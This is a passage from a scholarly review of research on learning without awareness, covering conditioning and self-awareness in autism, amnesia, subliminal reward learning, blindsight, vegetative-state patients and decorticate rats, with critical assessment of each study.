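*The Interplay between Emotion and Cognition in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Gaigg, 2012) compares four conditioning experiments. Bernier and colleagues showed autistic and non-autistic participants a red square that always ended with a puff of air to the throat. Both groups then startled more at a burst of noise when they saw the square. South and colleagues used two signals, one always followed by a startling noise and the other never, and again found no difference between the groups.

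Gaigg and Dermot Bowler obtained a different result. They showed participants four colours and followed one with the sound of a foghorn on 6 of its 12 appearances. The autistic participants' skin responses to that colour were weaker than the other participants'. In the fourth experiment, South's group used two colours and followed one with a puff of air a third of the time. The autistic participants learned this normally, but took longer to adjust when the colours swapped roles without warning.

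Gaigg concludes that autistic people have trouble learning when a signal predicts an event unreliably. The fourth experiment does not quite fit this conclusion, because its signal was even less reliable than the one in the foghorn experiment, yet the autistic participants still learned the first rule. The number of colours may have mattered more than reliability. With groups as small as 14, the foghorn result could also be partly chance.

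In *Enhanced social learning of threat in adults with autism*, Espinosa, Kleberg and colleagues (2020) tested 23 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults. The participants first watched a film of a man who received electric shocks when one colour appeared on his screen and never when another did. They then saw the same colours without receiving shocks. The autistic adults showed stronger skin responses to the colour paired with shocks, although they had looked less at the man's face while it was on his screen. In a second test, the participants received shocks themselves, and the autistic group did not learn more strongly than the non-autistic group.

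Espinosa and colleagues suggest that non-autistic people may calm themselves by thinking about what the other person is going through. Non-autistic participants who scored higher on empathy showed weaker learned fear. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on correlations in a small group, and the autistic adults were also much more anxious in general.

Before the second part, every participant had to adjust the shock until it was uncomfortable but not painful, so the autistic adults had to judge how unpleasant their own sensations were. This procedure would not have made sense if the experimenter had thought that autistic people lacked knowledge of their own sensations.

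### Rewards that change

Some autistic people respond less to smiles and praise than other people do. Schuetze and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults chose among slot machines that gave rewards at different rates. When the machines paid money, autistic participants chose the best one as often as the others did. When the reward was a happy face, they chose it less often. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a smile may have a lower λ for them, so they would learn less from it even if their learning worked in the usual way. The experimenters excluded 7 of the 17 autistic participants for not learning the task, so the result may not hold for autistic people generally.

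More often, differences appear after the rules change. In another experiment in the same review, 41 autistic people learned which choice brought a reward about as well as 37 others, but made more errors after the rewarded choice switched. *Children with autism sweat over lack of rewards* (DeWeerdt, 2015) describes a related finding in 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic boys who played a computer game for nickels or praise. When the rewards stopped, the number of skin responses fell quickly in the non-autistic boys. In the autistic boys it rose before falling, as if they kept expecting a reward for longer.

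The results are mixed. Several groups of autistic adolescents learned a card gambling task more slowly than their peers, while autistic six- and seven-year-olds did as well on it as theirs, and one group of autistic 8- to 16-year-olds did better. The researchers gave different tasks to people of different ages, many of whom had already had years of reward-based training.

Most of these studies left out autistic people with an intellectual disability. In *Reward devaluation in autistic children and adolescents with complex needs*, Lambrechts, Cook and colleagues (2020) adapted the outcome devaluation test to a touchscreen and gave it to 27 pupils from special schools, aged 4 to 15. Ten of them spoke little or not at all.

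A child could touch either of two coloured pictures, and each brought its own reward, such as a four-second clip from one of two cartoons. After 16 choices, the computer played one of the clips ten times in a row to make the child tired of it. The child then made another 16 choices without rewards. If the choices were goal-directed, the child would now touch the picture that had brought the repeated clip less often.

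On average, the children turned away from the overplayed cartoon, and from the overplayed tune in a second version, although Lambrechts and colleagues had expected no lasting effect. The shift was about 10% in each case, close to the 11% the researchers found in typically developing five-year-olds. A version with stickers showed a drop of similar size, but it was not statistically reliable. In that version, children had to wait for the stickers to roll out of a machine, and the different kinds of sticker were much alike.

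About half of the autistic children showed the effect individually. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the criterion was about two fewer touches out of 16, and a child touching pictures at random would meet it about three times in ten. The group averages are more convincing, though they exclude children who could not finish the task or who kept touching the same picture or the same side.

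Some autistic children with very little language seem to choose according to what they currently want. By Weiskrantz's reasoning, this is better evidence of awareness than a conditioned blink, but it is not evidence that they reflect on their wants.

### From false beliefs to self-awareness

The idea that autistic people lack self-awareness began with a test of whether children understand other people's beliefs. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith described it in *Does the Autistic Child Have a "Theory of Mind"?* (1985). A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who understands that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket will point to the basket.

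Of 20 autistic children, 16 pointed to the box. Most of the typically developing children passed, although they were younger, and so did most of the children with Down syndrome. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues concluded that autistic children lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people.

Frith and Francesca Happé extended the conclusion to the self in *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness: What Is It Like to Be Autistic?* (1999). Their reasoning has three steps:

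1. People who persistently fail false-belief tests cannot represent mental states as such.
2. People use the same mechanism to represent their own mental states as to represent those of others.
3. People who persistently fail the tests may therefore be unable to reflect on their own mental states.

Frith and Happé suggested this might be true, mainly of those who go on failing. They thought more able autistic people might acquire self-awareness late and by a harder route.

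Carruthers drew a similar conclusion in *Autism as Mind-Blindness* (1996), arguing that autistic people are as blind to their own mental states as to other people's. Together with his view that conscious experience requires the ability to think about it, this suggests that some autistic people's pains are not conscious. The same reasoning would apply to typically developing three-year-olds, most of whom also fail false-belief tests. Few parents would accept that a three-year-old with an earache has no conscious pain, which is a good reason to doubt at least one of the two views.

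The first step is weak because a child can also fail the test by not following the story or not understanding the question, which has a complicated structure. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal found in 1995 that most of the deaf children they tested, aged 8 to 13, also failed a false-belief test. Many deaf children with hearing parents learn to sign late and miss years of conversation about what people think and want. Their failures are a reason to teach sign language early, and nobody takes them as evidence that the children are unaware of their own minds.

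Many autistic people pass false-belief tests. Four of the 20 autistic children in the original experiment did. Happé found in 1995 that autistic children had an even chance of passing once their vocabulary was about that of a typical nine-year-old, whereas other children had the same chance with the vocabulary of a four-year-old. This is a real difference, but it shows that the ability develops late, not that it is missing. Defenders of the theory reply that those who pass may have worked out the answer by reasoning, without the quick intuition that other people have. But someone who reasons correctly about beliefs must have the concept of a belief, and can apply it to themselves.

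Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau make a more general criticism in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019). They argue that several classic findings have failed to replicate. They also doubt that tests of theory of mind measure a single ability, because people who do well on one often do badly on another. They add that the scores depend heavily on language and poorly predict how autistic people behave socially.

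Gaigg disagrees, and considers it well established that autistic people have difficulty understanding mental states in a wide range of situations. The two views are partly compatible. Autistic people could do worse on average, particularly when they must read unfamiliar people quickly, even if most of them understand that people have minds. Some of the difficulty may also arise from the interaction between people. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2025) asked 311 adults to pass information along chains of people, and found that all-autistic, all-non-autistic and mixed chains did about equally well.

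The second step is also in dispute. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in *Mindreading* (2003) that people detect their own mental states with a separate, simpler mechanism. Children must infer what Sally believes from what she has seen, but they seem to need no such inference to know that they want a marble. If Nichols and Stich are right, someone could be poor at understanding others and still know their own mind well. Carruthers thinks instead that people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others.

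Even if Carruthers is right about this, the third step goes too far. False beliefs are difficult to understand, and a child who cannot yet do so may still know that they are hungry or that their stomach hurts. Baron-Cohen's own later theory allows for this. As Gaigg explains it, several mechanisms work together when people understand minds. The earliest, which detect that someone wants something, sees something or is angry, are qualitatively intact in autism, though they may develop late. The difficulties begin with the mechanisms for shared attention and for understanding beliefs.

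### What autistic people report

Some autistic people can describe their own mental states, which suggests that they can reflect on them. In 1994 Russell Hurlburt, Happé and Frith gave three men with Asperger's syndrome a device that beeped at random moments of the day. At each beep, the men noted what was in their minds, and the researchers later interviewed them about it. All three could do this. They described mainly pictures, whereas other people in such studies also commonly report inner speech and feelings.

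The researchers saw a connection with theory of mind, because the man who did worst on the false-belief tests also had the most trouble describing his experiences. Three people are too few to establish a connection, and he may have found both the test stories and the long interviews hard to follow. But the study shows that some autistic people can report their inner experience, and that its form may be unusual.

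Temple Grandin, an autistic professor of animal science, describes her own mind in a similar way. In *Consciousness in Animals and People with Autism* (Grandin, 1998), she writes that she thinks in pictures and does not use language to form thoughts or make decisions. Once, when an elk ran towards the motorway she was driving on, three pictures came to her within a second. In the first, another car hit hers from behind because she had braked hard. In the second, the elk came through the windscreen. In the third, which she chose, she slowed down gently and the elk passed in front of her.

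On another occasion her car skidded on ice. No pictures came to mind, and she swore uncontrollably and jerked the wheel the wrong way. Yet she recalls that "my conscious self was observing" and could not believe what was happening. She has reflective awareness by any ordinary standard, since she noticed that she had lost control of her own reactions and later explained how this differed from a deliberate choice.

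Grandin remarks that philosophers who think the highest form of consciousness requires language would have to conclude that she is not fully conscious. She also accepts that simple conditioned responses may not require consciousness, which is part of the case against inferring awareness from conditioning. However, her own life is a poor example of learning without awareness.

Her account is limited because it relies on her memory of events that lasted seconds, and because an articulate professor's experience does not show what a child who has no words experiences. But the theory that autism removes self-awareness was supposed to apply to all autistic people, so one clear exception is enough to refute it.

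### Judging one's own knowledge

Experiments on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, provide a check that depends less on description. Someone who cannot remember the capital of Australia may still feel sure that they would recognise it in a list. If people who have this feeling usually pick the right answer, and people who lack it usually do not, they have some accurate knowledge of their own memory.

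In a 2013 study by Dominika Wojcik, Chris Moulin and Céline Souchay, autistic children accurately predicted whether they would recognise answers to general-knowledge questions, but were less accurate about word pairs they had just learned. In a 2016 study by Catherine Grainger, David Williams and Sophie Lind, autistic adolescents and adults judged how well they had learned something as accurately as non-autistic people did.

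*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2021), by Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues, provides the best evidence on the other side. Autistic children and adolescents were less accurate than others at explicitly judging their own performance. In another experiment, non-autistic adults became less accurate at this when they had to think about someone else's mind at the same time. Both results fit the idea that people use some of the same resources to understand themselves and others.

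This supports only a weaker version of Frith and Happé's second step. The autistic participants were less accurate on average, which is very different from being unaware. A person who is overconfident about an exam has still formed a view of what they know. The differences also appear in some tasks and not others, which would be surprising if autistic people lacked a general capacity to think about their own minds.

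### Alexithymia

Many autistic people have trouble identifying and describing their own emotions, a difficulty called alexithymia. A person with alexithymia may notice a racing heart and a tight stomach but be unable to tell whether they are frightened, angry or ill. Emily Kinnaird, Catherine Stewart and Kate Tchanturia combined earlier studies in *Investigating Alexithymia in Autism* (2019) and found that about 50% of autistic people scored above the usual threshold for alexithymia, compared with about 5% of non-autistic people.

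These figures are the best support for the claim that some autistic people have reduced reflective awareness, but they are also evidence against extending that claim to autistic people in general. Half of autistic people do not have alexithymia, and some non-autistic people do, so it is not part of autism itself. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues have argued that researchers often attribute emotional differences to autism when they come from alexithymia. In one of their experiments, published in 2010, people watched someone close to them receive painful stimulation. Activity in the insula, a region of the cortex involved in feeling the state of the body, was weaker in people with more alexithymia, and autism made no further difference.

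Researchers usually measure alexithymia with a questionnaire on which people report, among other things, whether they are often confused about which emotion they are feeling. To answer yes truthfully, a person must have noticed a feeling, tried to name it and remembered that this was hard. A high score therefore indicates trouble classifying emotions and also presupposes a good deal of reflection. People with no reflective awareness could complete the questionnaire only by guessing or repeating what others had told them.

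The answers also suggest that respondents did have a feeling, even if it confused them. Someone who cannot tell whether a churning stomach is fear or illness may still find it very unpleasant. An autistic person with alexithymia may know that they feel dreadful without knowing what the feeling is, so even Bermond's definition of suffering would not exclude them.

### Pain and feeling

Autistic people's reports and reactions do not support the idea that they lack sentience. In all four of the fear experiments that Gaigg compares, autistic and non-autistic participants had similar bodily responses to the unpleasant event itself. Such responses do not prove that the participants felt anything, but they are no evidence that the air puffs and noises affected autistic people less. Grandin describes years of anxiety attacks in which she woke at three in the morning with a pounding heart, ready to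 flee although there was no threat, until medication stopped the attacks.

Clinicians used to think that many autistic people were insensitive to pain, partly because some autistic children hardly react to injuries. Tseela Hoffman and colleagues tested this in *Indifference or Hypersensitivity?* (2023), with 52 autistic and 52 non-autistic adults. The two groups began to feel pain at similar levels of stimulation, but the autistic adults rated the stronger stimuli as more painful than the non-autistic adults did. All the participants could use a rating scale, so the study does not establish how pain feels to people who cannot.

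Most of the laboratory studies of conditioning tested the autistic people who are best able to describe their experience. These participants clearly learned and were clearly aware. There is good evidence that autistic children with little or no language also learn, but very little evidence about whether they reflect on their own minds. Some of these children may reflect less than others of their age, but failing a language-based test cannot show this, and no test has shown that they do not reflect at all.

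Even if a future test showed this for some children, their crying and pulling away from a shock or burn would still be reasons to think they suffered. A carer who takes a non-speaking child's silence as a sign of comfort may miss a broken bone.

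## Adults who cannot report what they have learned

Psychologists have looked for learning without awareness mainly in adults, because most adults, unlike rats and children without language, can tell an experimenter what they noticed during training. Participants first learn a response and then answer questions about it.

Experimenters usually ask people one of two questions. Some flash a signal so briefly that people may not see it, then ask whether they did. Others leave the signal in plain view and ask whether people noticed what followed it. This second question tests contingency awareness. In nearly all of these experiments, people were well aware of the air puff or shock, or of the money they won and lost, but neither question is about how the puff or shock felt.

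### Amnesia and the conditioned blink

People with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain often cannot remember new events for more than a few minutes, although they can still reason and hold a conversation. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire gave eyeblink training to four such patients and 48 healthy volunteers. The participants watched a silent film while hearing two sounds, a tone and a burst of white noise. A puff of air followed one sound and never the other, so more blinking at the sound paired with the puff was evidence of learning. The task had delay versions and trace versions, in which a gap of half a second or a second separated the sound from the puff. After 120 trials, everyone answered true-or-false questions about which sound came before the puff.

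The patients learned the delay task at a normal rate but did not learn the trace task, and none showed any knowledge of the pattern afterwards. Healthy volunteers learned the delay task equally well whether or not they had noticed the pattern, but only those who had noticed it learned the trace task. Clark and Squire concluded that only the trace task requires conscious knowledge of the pattern, which the hippocampus helps to form.

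Clark describes several follow-up experiments in *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*. In one, a demanding second task kept people from noticing the pattern. This disrupted trace learning but left delay learning intact. Explaining the pattern to people in advance improved their trace learning.

A later experiment set conscious expectation against conditioning. The same signal came sometimes with a puff and sometimes alone, in runs of up to four, and the chance of a puff did not depend on earlier trials. People still committed the gambler's fallacy, thinking another puff unlikely after several in a row. The 20 people in the delay group blinked most after such a run, when they least expected a puff. The 18 people in the trace group blinked more the more they expected a puff.

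These groups were small. In another of the experiments, 20 people had delay training with a single signal and 20 had trace training. The correlation between how much people knew about the pattern and how often they blinked was −0.13 in the delay group and 0.49 in the trace group. With so few people, even a difference this large just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The patient Henry Molaison does not fit the pattern well. Surgeons had removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Diana Woodruff-Pak reported in 1993 that he learned both a trace task and a delay task. Two years later he relearned the trace task in about a tenth as many trials, although he had no memory of the apparatus or the experimenters. He may have noticed the relation between the stimuli during each session and then forgotten it, but his blinks improved without any lasting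 knowledge that he could report.

### Doubts about the questionnaires

In *The Role of Awareness in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2002), Peter Lovibond and David Shanks reviewed a decade of research. They concluded that most of the evidence fitted the view that people must be aware of a relation to show conditioning, and that many experiments had used inadequate measures of awareness. Experimenters may give a questionnaire too late, ask about the wrong thing, or class people with partial knowledge as unaware.

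Questioning people after training is a particular problem in amnesia, because a patient could know during training that a puff is coming and forget it before the questions begin. The patients' failure to learn the trace task weakens this objection, since they had the same chance to notice and forget the pattern there. However, the pattern may be easier to notice when the sound and the puff overlap.

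Questionnaires can also exaggerate awareness. *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning and Awareness Revisited* (1997) describes 140 adults who had eyeblink training, most of them while doing something else. Their descriptions of the pattern were unrelated to how well they learned. Of those who received signals and air puffs that were never paired, 27% reported a relation that did not exist.

Other laboratories have not found the sharp contrast between delay and trace learning. Knuttinen (2001) found that awareness was associated with better learning in both tasks. Squire's group responded in 2005 with new evidence that people can learn the delay task without awareness if the signals are simple. Lovibond and colleagues then used the Clark and Squire procedure. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011) reports two experiments in which only aware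 participants learned either task. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (2013) again linked awareness to blinking in both tasks, in a larger experiment with 166 people and a disguised pattern.

A correlation cannot show that awareness causes the learning, because people who learn well might also notice more. *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* (Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond, 2016) varied what people knew while keeping the task the same. Eighty students practised two tasks separately. In one, they pressed a button when they heard a tone but not when they felt an air puff. In the other, they watched coloured shapes and pressed a different button whenever a shape repeated. The experimenters then combined the tasks for 240 trials. For three of the four groups, one shape always came before the puff and the other three shapes before the tone.

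| Group (20 students each) | What the experimenters told them | Aware of the pattern afterwards | Extra blinking at the shape before the puff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Which shape came before the puff | 20 | Strong from the start |
| Relational | That the two tasks were related | 16 | Developed gradually |
| Uninformed | Nothing about a relation | 9 | No more than in the random group |
| Random | Nothing, and there was no pattern | Not applicable | None expected |

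The fifteen students in the relational and uninformed groups who remained unaware showed no reliable conditioning. They had not ignored the shapes or the puffs, because they did almost perfectly on tasks that required attention to both.

The experiment is good evidence that knowing a rule can change how people blink, but weaker evidence that people cannot learn without knowing the rule. Only 15 students were unaware of the rule, so the results are compatible with either no learning or a moderate amount. Each shape also appeared 1.25 seconds before the puff, and cerebellar learning works best when the interval is less than about half a second. In reply to this kind of objection, Weidemann and colleagues argue that a theory of automatic learning becomes hard to test if its defenders can always say that the automatic system was inactive.

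They also dispute the evidence from the gambler's fallacy. A puff may make people more likely to blink for a while regardless of what they have learned, so blinking would increase after a run of puffs even if the association had not strengthened. This could explain the results in the delay group, but not why the trace group did the opposite. The amnesic patients are still the best evidence that people can learn to blink without knowledge they can later report. Among healthy adults, the evidence is now much more mixed than it was in 1998.

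### Learned fear

Researchers have also tried to condition fear without awareness, usually by pairing one picture or sound with a shock and presenting another without one. They hide these signals or distract the participants, then test whether people who noticed no pattern sweat or startle more at the signal paired with the shock.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* (Mertens and Engelhard, 2020) covers 41 such studies of healthy people, excluding eyeblink experiments. In 25 of them, the researchers concluded that people could learn fear without awareness, at least under some conditions. Thirty studies reported enough statistics to combine, and their average effect was 0.49, or about half a standard deviation, which would ordinarily be a respectable size.

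However, Mertens and Engelhard found methodological problems in 39 of the 41 studies, and the better studies were less likely to support learning without awareness. The studies were also small. In half of them, 18 or fewer participants counted as unaware.

An unreliable questionnaire can misclassify aware learners as unaware. Suppose a participant has noticed which picture comes before the shock but answers the questions carelessly. The experimenter classes this person as unaware, and their sweating at the picture looks like unconscious learning.

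The order of trials can also mislead researchers. Experimenters usually avoid giving many shocks in a row, so a shock becomes more likely after a trial without one. Someone who has learned this pattern will sweat more on shock trials even if they cannot tell the two signals apart. Only 3 of the 41 studies dealt with this problem adequately.

Finally, researchers seem to have published successes more readily than failures. If an effect is real, most significant p-values should be well below 0.05. Of the 20 significant p-values in these studies, 9 were below 0.025 and 11 were above. Correcting for studies that appeared to be missing reduced the average effect to 0.33, and Mertens and Engelhard doubt that this correction is sufficient. They conclude that there is no convincing evidence that people learn fear without noticing the pattern. That conclusion is fair, but studies this weak could not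 show that people never do.

Some researchers argue from evolution that animals can learn fear although they probably lack awareness, so people should be able to learn it without awareness too. Mertens and Engelhard reply that some animals may well be aware. Their reply exposes a risk of circular reasoning, since it would be circular to use animals to show that learning does not require awareness and then use that result to show that animal learning is no evidence of awareness.

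### Reward and punishment with hidden signals

In 1959 Ralph Hefferline, Brian Keenan and Richard Harford described people who learned an action without knowing that they were performing it. The participants listened to music with an unpleasant noise over it. A twitch of a thumb muscle, too small to see, switched the noise off for a while, and the twitches became more frequent. Participants who had not been told about the twitch did not realise that their thumbs controlled the noise. One was convinced that he was switching it off with an elaborate series of tiny movements of his hands, ankles and jaw. The experiment was small, and although these participants were unaware of their action, they could hear the noise.

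In a later study, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) hid the cue for when to act. They flashed an abstract symbol for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled patterns, which made it very hard to see. On each trial, participants could make a safe response and win nothing, or take a risk. Depending on the symbol, the risky response won a pound, lost a pound or changed nothing. The 20 participants could see these results and had been told to follow their intuition.

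Over three sessions of 120 trials each, the participants won £7.50 on average, and by the end they chose correctly 63% of the time. When they later saw the symbols clearly, they preferred the ones that had won them money over the ones that had lost them money. Activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, varied with the prediction errors that a simple learning rule generated from each person's wins and losses. In a separate test, the participants judged whether two hidden symbols were the same or different, and were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

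In *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018) point out a weakness in that comparison. The test of seeing had 120 trials and the learning task had 360, so weak learning was easier to detect than weak seeing. Pessiglione and colleagues also used a more lenient statistical test for learning than for seeing.

In their own experiment, Reber and colleagues showed 29 people pictures of objects at four levels of visibility, with equal numbers of trials for learning and for identifying the pictures. When the pictures were clear, nearly everyone learned. At the third level, people took the risky option after 67% of the rewarding pictures and 36% of the punishing ones. At the faintest level, the figures were 50% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reber and colleagues estimated that people would not have learned at all if they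 had seen nothing. One possible problem, they note, is that the pictures always became fainter as the experiment went on, so people may have kept looking for them when they should have been following their intuition.

Lina Skora's group has repeatedly failed to find unconscious learning. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) adjusted the exposure time for each person, checked awareness on every trial, and found evidence against such learning. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) also found evidence against it when they tried to replicate the 2008 result.

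Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people could unconsciously use what they had already learned. Participants easily learned to approach one visible symbol and avoid another, but they could no longer respond correctly when the experimenters hid the same symbols. The same participants also tried to learn about a new pair of symbols that they never saw clearly, and their choices on those trials were at chance. The data were about 17 times more likely if participants had learned nothing than if they had learned as much as the researchers predicted. The predicted effect was large, but the conclusion also holds for an effect of the size that the 2008 experiment suggested. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, extend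 the claim to habits, which psychologists often assume to run without awareness.

Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), however, found in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* that people learned from hidden signals as long as they attended to the right place on the screen. In *Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice*, signals that people had already learned to associate with rewards affected their choices when flashed for only 16 milliseconds. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result, although a general push towards reward is a simpler effect than choosing correctly between approach and avoidance.

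On balance, the stricter experiments make it doubtful that people can learn from reward and punishment when they cannot see the signal. They do not show that the lack of awareness is what prevents learning, because a 33-millisecond flash also produces a weaker response in the brain, which may be too weak to learn from whether or not awareness matters. A better test would use a strong signal that stays in view but that the person does not consciously see.

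### Blindsight

People with blindsight, who respond correctly to things they report not seeing, come close to meeting this requirement. In 2003 Alfons Hamm and colleagues described a patient blinded by damage to the visual cortex. They repeatedly showed a visual signal before a shock, and the patient came to startle more strongly when the signal was present. The patient felt the shocks but did not report seeing the signal.

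This evidence concerns learned fear in one person. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021) knew of no other research on learned visual associations in people with blindsight, so the evidence about reward comes from monkeys. The same laboratory had already removed the primary visual cortex from one side of the brain in several monkeys. *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons* describes two of these monkeys, which were shown one signal before a large drink of juice and another before a small one. After about 200 trials a day for 12 days, the monkeys licked more in anticipation of the large drink, and did so about equally whether the signals appeared on the affected side or the healthy side.

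Kato and colleagues then tested operant learning. Two monkeys searched a blank screen with their eyes for a hidden area. When a monkey's gaze settled there, a small rectangle appeared at the edge of the screen, and juice followed two seconds later. The monkeys had already learned that the rectangle meant juice. They found the area faster and faster even when the rectangle appeared on the affected side, with reliable improvement in 12 of the 15 fully analysed sessions. Without the rectangle, they did not learn, although the juice still came, so it was the rectangle that reinforced the eye movements.

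The monkeys stopped searching after a rectangle appeared on the healthy side, as if they knew they had found the place, but kept looking nearby after one appeared on the affected side. Kato and colleagues infer that the monkeys were unaware of the rectangle on the affected side or unsure about it. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys classified lights they could detect as blanks. Together, these findings make it plausible that Kato's monkeys did not see that rectangle normally, though an unsure monkey might still have seen something faint.

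If the inference is right, an event can reinforce an action even if the animal does not consciously see it. That would not quite contradict Skora's results, because the monkeys had thousands of trials, while the people in the 2024 experiment had 70 to learn each pair of symbols. The rectangle also had value only because it had come before juice, and there is no evidence that the monkeys did not taste or enjoy the juice.

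### Patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state

After a severe brain injury, some people open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this a vegetative state. Patients in a minimally conscious state show occasional signs of awareness, such as following a mirror with their eyes. Since none of these patients can reliably answer questions, Clark and Squire's finding offered a possible way to test them for awareness. If trace conditioning requires awareness, a patient who learns a trace task must be aware.

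In *Classical Conditioning in the Vegetative and Minimally Conscious State* (2009), Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues played two tones to about 20 patients in these states. One tone was followed, after a half-second gap, by a puff of air to the eye. Electrodes near the eye recorded muscle activity. Some patients, including some diagnosed as vegetative, came to respond more to the tone that predicted the puff, and their response grew as the puff approached. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol showed no such learning. Patients with less shrinkage of the cortex tended to learn more, and learning predicted recovery well.

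Bekinschtein and colleagues suggested that these patients may have some conscious processing that ordinary examinations miss. Alternatively, trace conditioning may not require awareness. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because there was no independent way to tell which patients were aware. The link between learning and recovery does not distinguish between them either, because a less damaged brain may be better at both.

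Other evidence casts doubt on trace conditioning as a test of awareness. Sea slugs can learn to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time, and few people believe that they could state the rule. Anat Arzi and colleagues reported in 2012 that people learned a trace task in their sleep. The researchers played tones followed by pleasant or unpleasant smells, and the sleepers began to sniff more deeply at tones that had preceded pleasant smells. They did the same after waking, though they did not know they had learned anything. The sleepers may have experienced the smells in some way at the time, but they did not have the reportable knowledge that Clark and Squire's volunteers needed to learn.

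Bekinschtein and colleagues answered such objections in *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients* (2011), where they still considered trace conditioning one of the best available tests of awareness in people who cannot report it. Trace conditioning could be a useful sign of awareness in a human patient even if simpler animals learn across a gap by other means. But the experiments that found the same link with awareness in delay and trace learning weaken the case for treating trace learning as special.

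Two studies give better reasons to think that some of these patients are aware. In 2009 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues used a standard behavioural scale to examine 44 patients whose medical teams considered them vegetative, and found signs of consciousness in 18. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues studied 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands. They asked the patients to perform mental tasks, such as imagining playing tennis, and brain recordings showed that 60 did so. A patient who learns to anticipate an air puff is therefore a poor example of learning without awareness, because the patient may be aware. For the same reason, a doctor should not assume that an unresponsive patient feels no pain.

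### Rewards that people do not notice

A few experiments bear more directly on feeling because they involve rewards that people did not notice. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on fish pain, describes one in which people with a past opioid addiction pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they could not feel them. Their reports suggest that a drug can sustain an action without noticeable pleasure. But they could have felt a slight improvement in mood that they did not attribute to the drug, or that was too faint to mention.

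In another experiment in the review, people squeezed a handle for money. They squeezed harder when an image of a larger sum flashed on the screen, even when the image appeared too briefly to see. Only the image went unnoticed, since the participants knew they were working for money and presumably wanted it.

The review notes that the experimenters had told participants what to do. The unnoticed rewards affected how hard the participants worked, but did not teach them a new action. It is not known whether a person could learn a new action through a reward they never noticed.

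## Rats without a neocortex

Rats cannot report what they notice, but rats without a neocortex offer another way to look for learning without awareness. If awareness depends on the neocortex, as many scientists believe, then any learning in these rats happens without awareness. Researchers have trained such rats with milk, food and shocks, and have trained rats with even less forebrain by stimulating the part that remained.

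### Waiting for milk

Jaldow and Oakley (1990), in *Performance on a differential reinforcement of low-rate schedule in neodecorticated rats*, trained five rats that had lost an average of 98.9% of the neocortex. Five sham-operated rats had holes drilled in the skull but no brain tissue removed. Another five had lost about three quarters of the hippocampus. The surgeon had to cut through some cortex to reach the hippocampus, so to control for this damage, a fourth group lost only a similar piece of cortex.

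The rats were hungry, and their reward was diluted condensed milk, which a small cup raised into a food tray. A light marked the lever that delivered the milk. The experimenter first rewarded a rat for moving towards this lever, then gradually required more until the rat had to press it. The rats without a neocortex learned to press reliably in 4.0 sessions, compared with 5.4 for the sham-operated rats. With so few animals, the difference could easily be due to chance.

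Jaldow and Oakley then made the task harder by giving milk only for a press that came at least 12 seconds after the last one. An early press earned no milk and restarted the 12-second wait. To do well, a rat had to hold back from the action that earned the milk. Each rat had a half-hour session every day for 60 days.

| Group (5 rats each) | Sessions to learn to press | Presses per session, first four sessions | Presses per session, last four sessions | Most common wait between presses at the end |
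|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neocortex | 4.0 | 418 | 250 | 6–8 seconds |
| Sham operation | 5.4 | 339 | 126 | 12–14 seconds |
| Most of hippocampus removed | 4.8 | 524 | 203 | 10–12 seconds |
| Small piece of cortex removed | 5.2 | 333 | 130 | 12–14 seconds |

The last column leaves out rapid double presses, which were common in every group.

The rats without a neocortex pressed 40% less at the end than at the beginning. They might simply have been losing interest, so it matters when they pressed as well as how often. Counting the presses that came after each length of wait is misleading, because a rat that presses early loses the chance to press late in the same wait. Suppose a rat presses 100 times, 80 of them before 12 seconds have passed and 10 between 12 and 14 seconds. Those 10 are only a tenth of all its presses, but the rat waited 12 seconds only 20 times, so it pressed in the next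 two seconds on half of those occasions.

Jaldow and Oakley calculated this second figure for each two-second stretch. With training, the rats without a neocortex became less likely to press in the first six seconds and more likely to press after 12 seconds. By the end, they were most likely to press in the eight seconds after milk became available. If they had been losing interest, they would have become less likely to press at every point.

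The experiment had no yoked partners, but excitement about milk is unlikely to make a rat wait longer before pressing, so the timing is good evidence that the rats had learned something about when pressing produced milk. This is closer to plastic behaviour in Ng's sense than a conditioned blink is. An outcome devaluation test would be needed to tell whether the rats pressed out of habit or because they currently wanted the milk.

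### Why they earned less milk

The rats without a neocortex still earned far fewer rewards than the two groups with an intact hippocampus and most or all of the cortex. They pressed about once every seven seconds. A rat that pressed twice at that rate waited 14 seconds in all without earning a reward.

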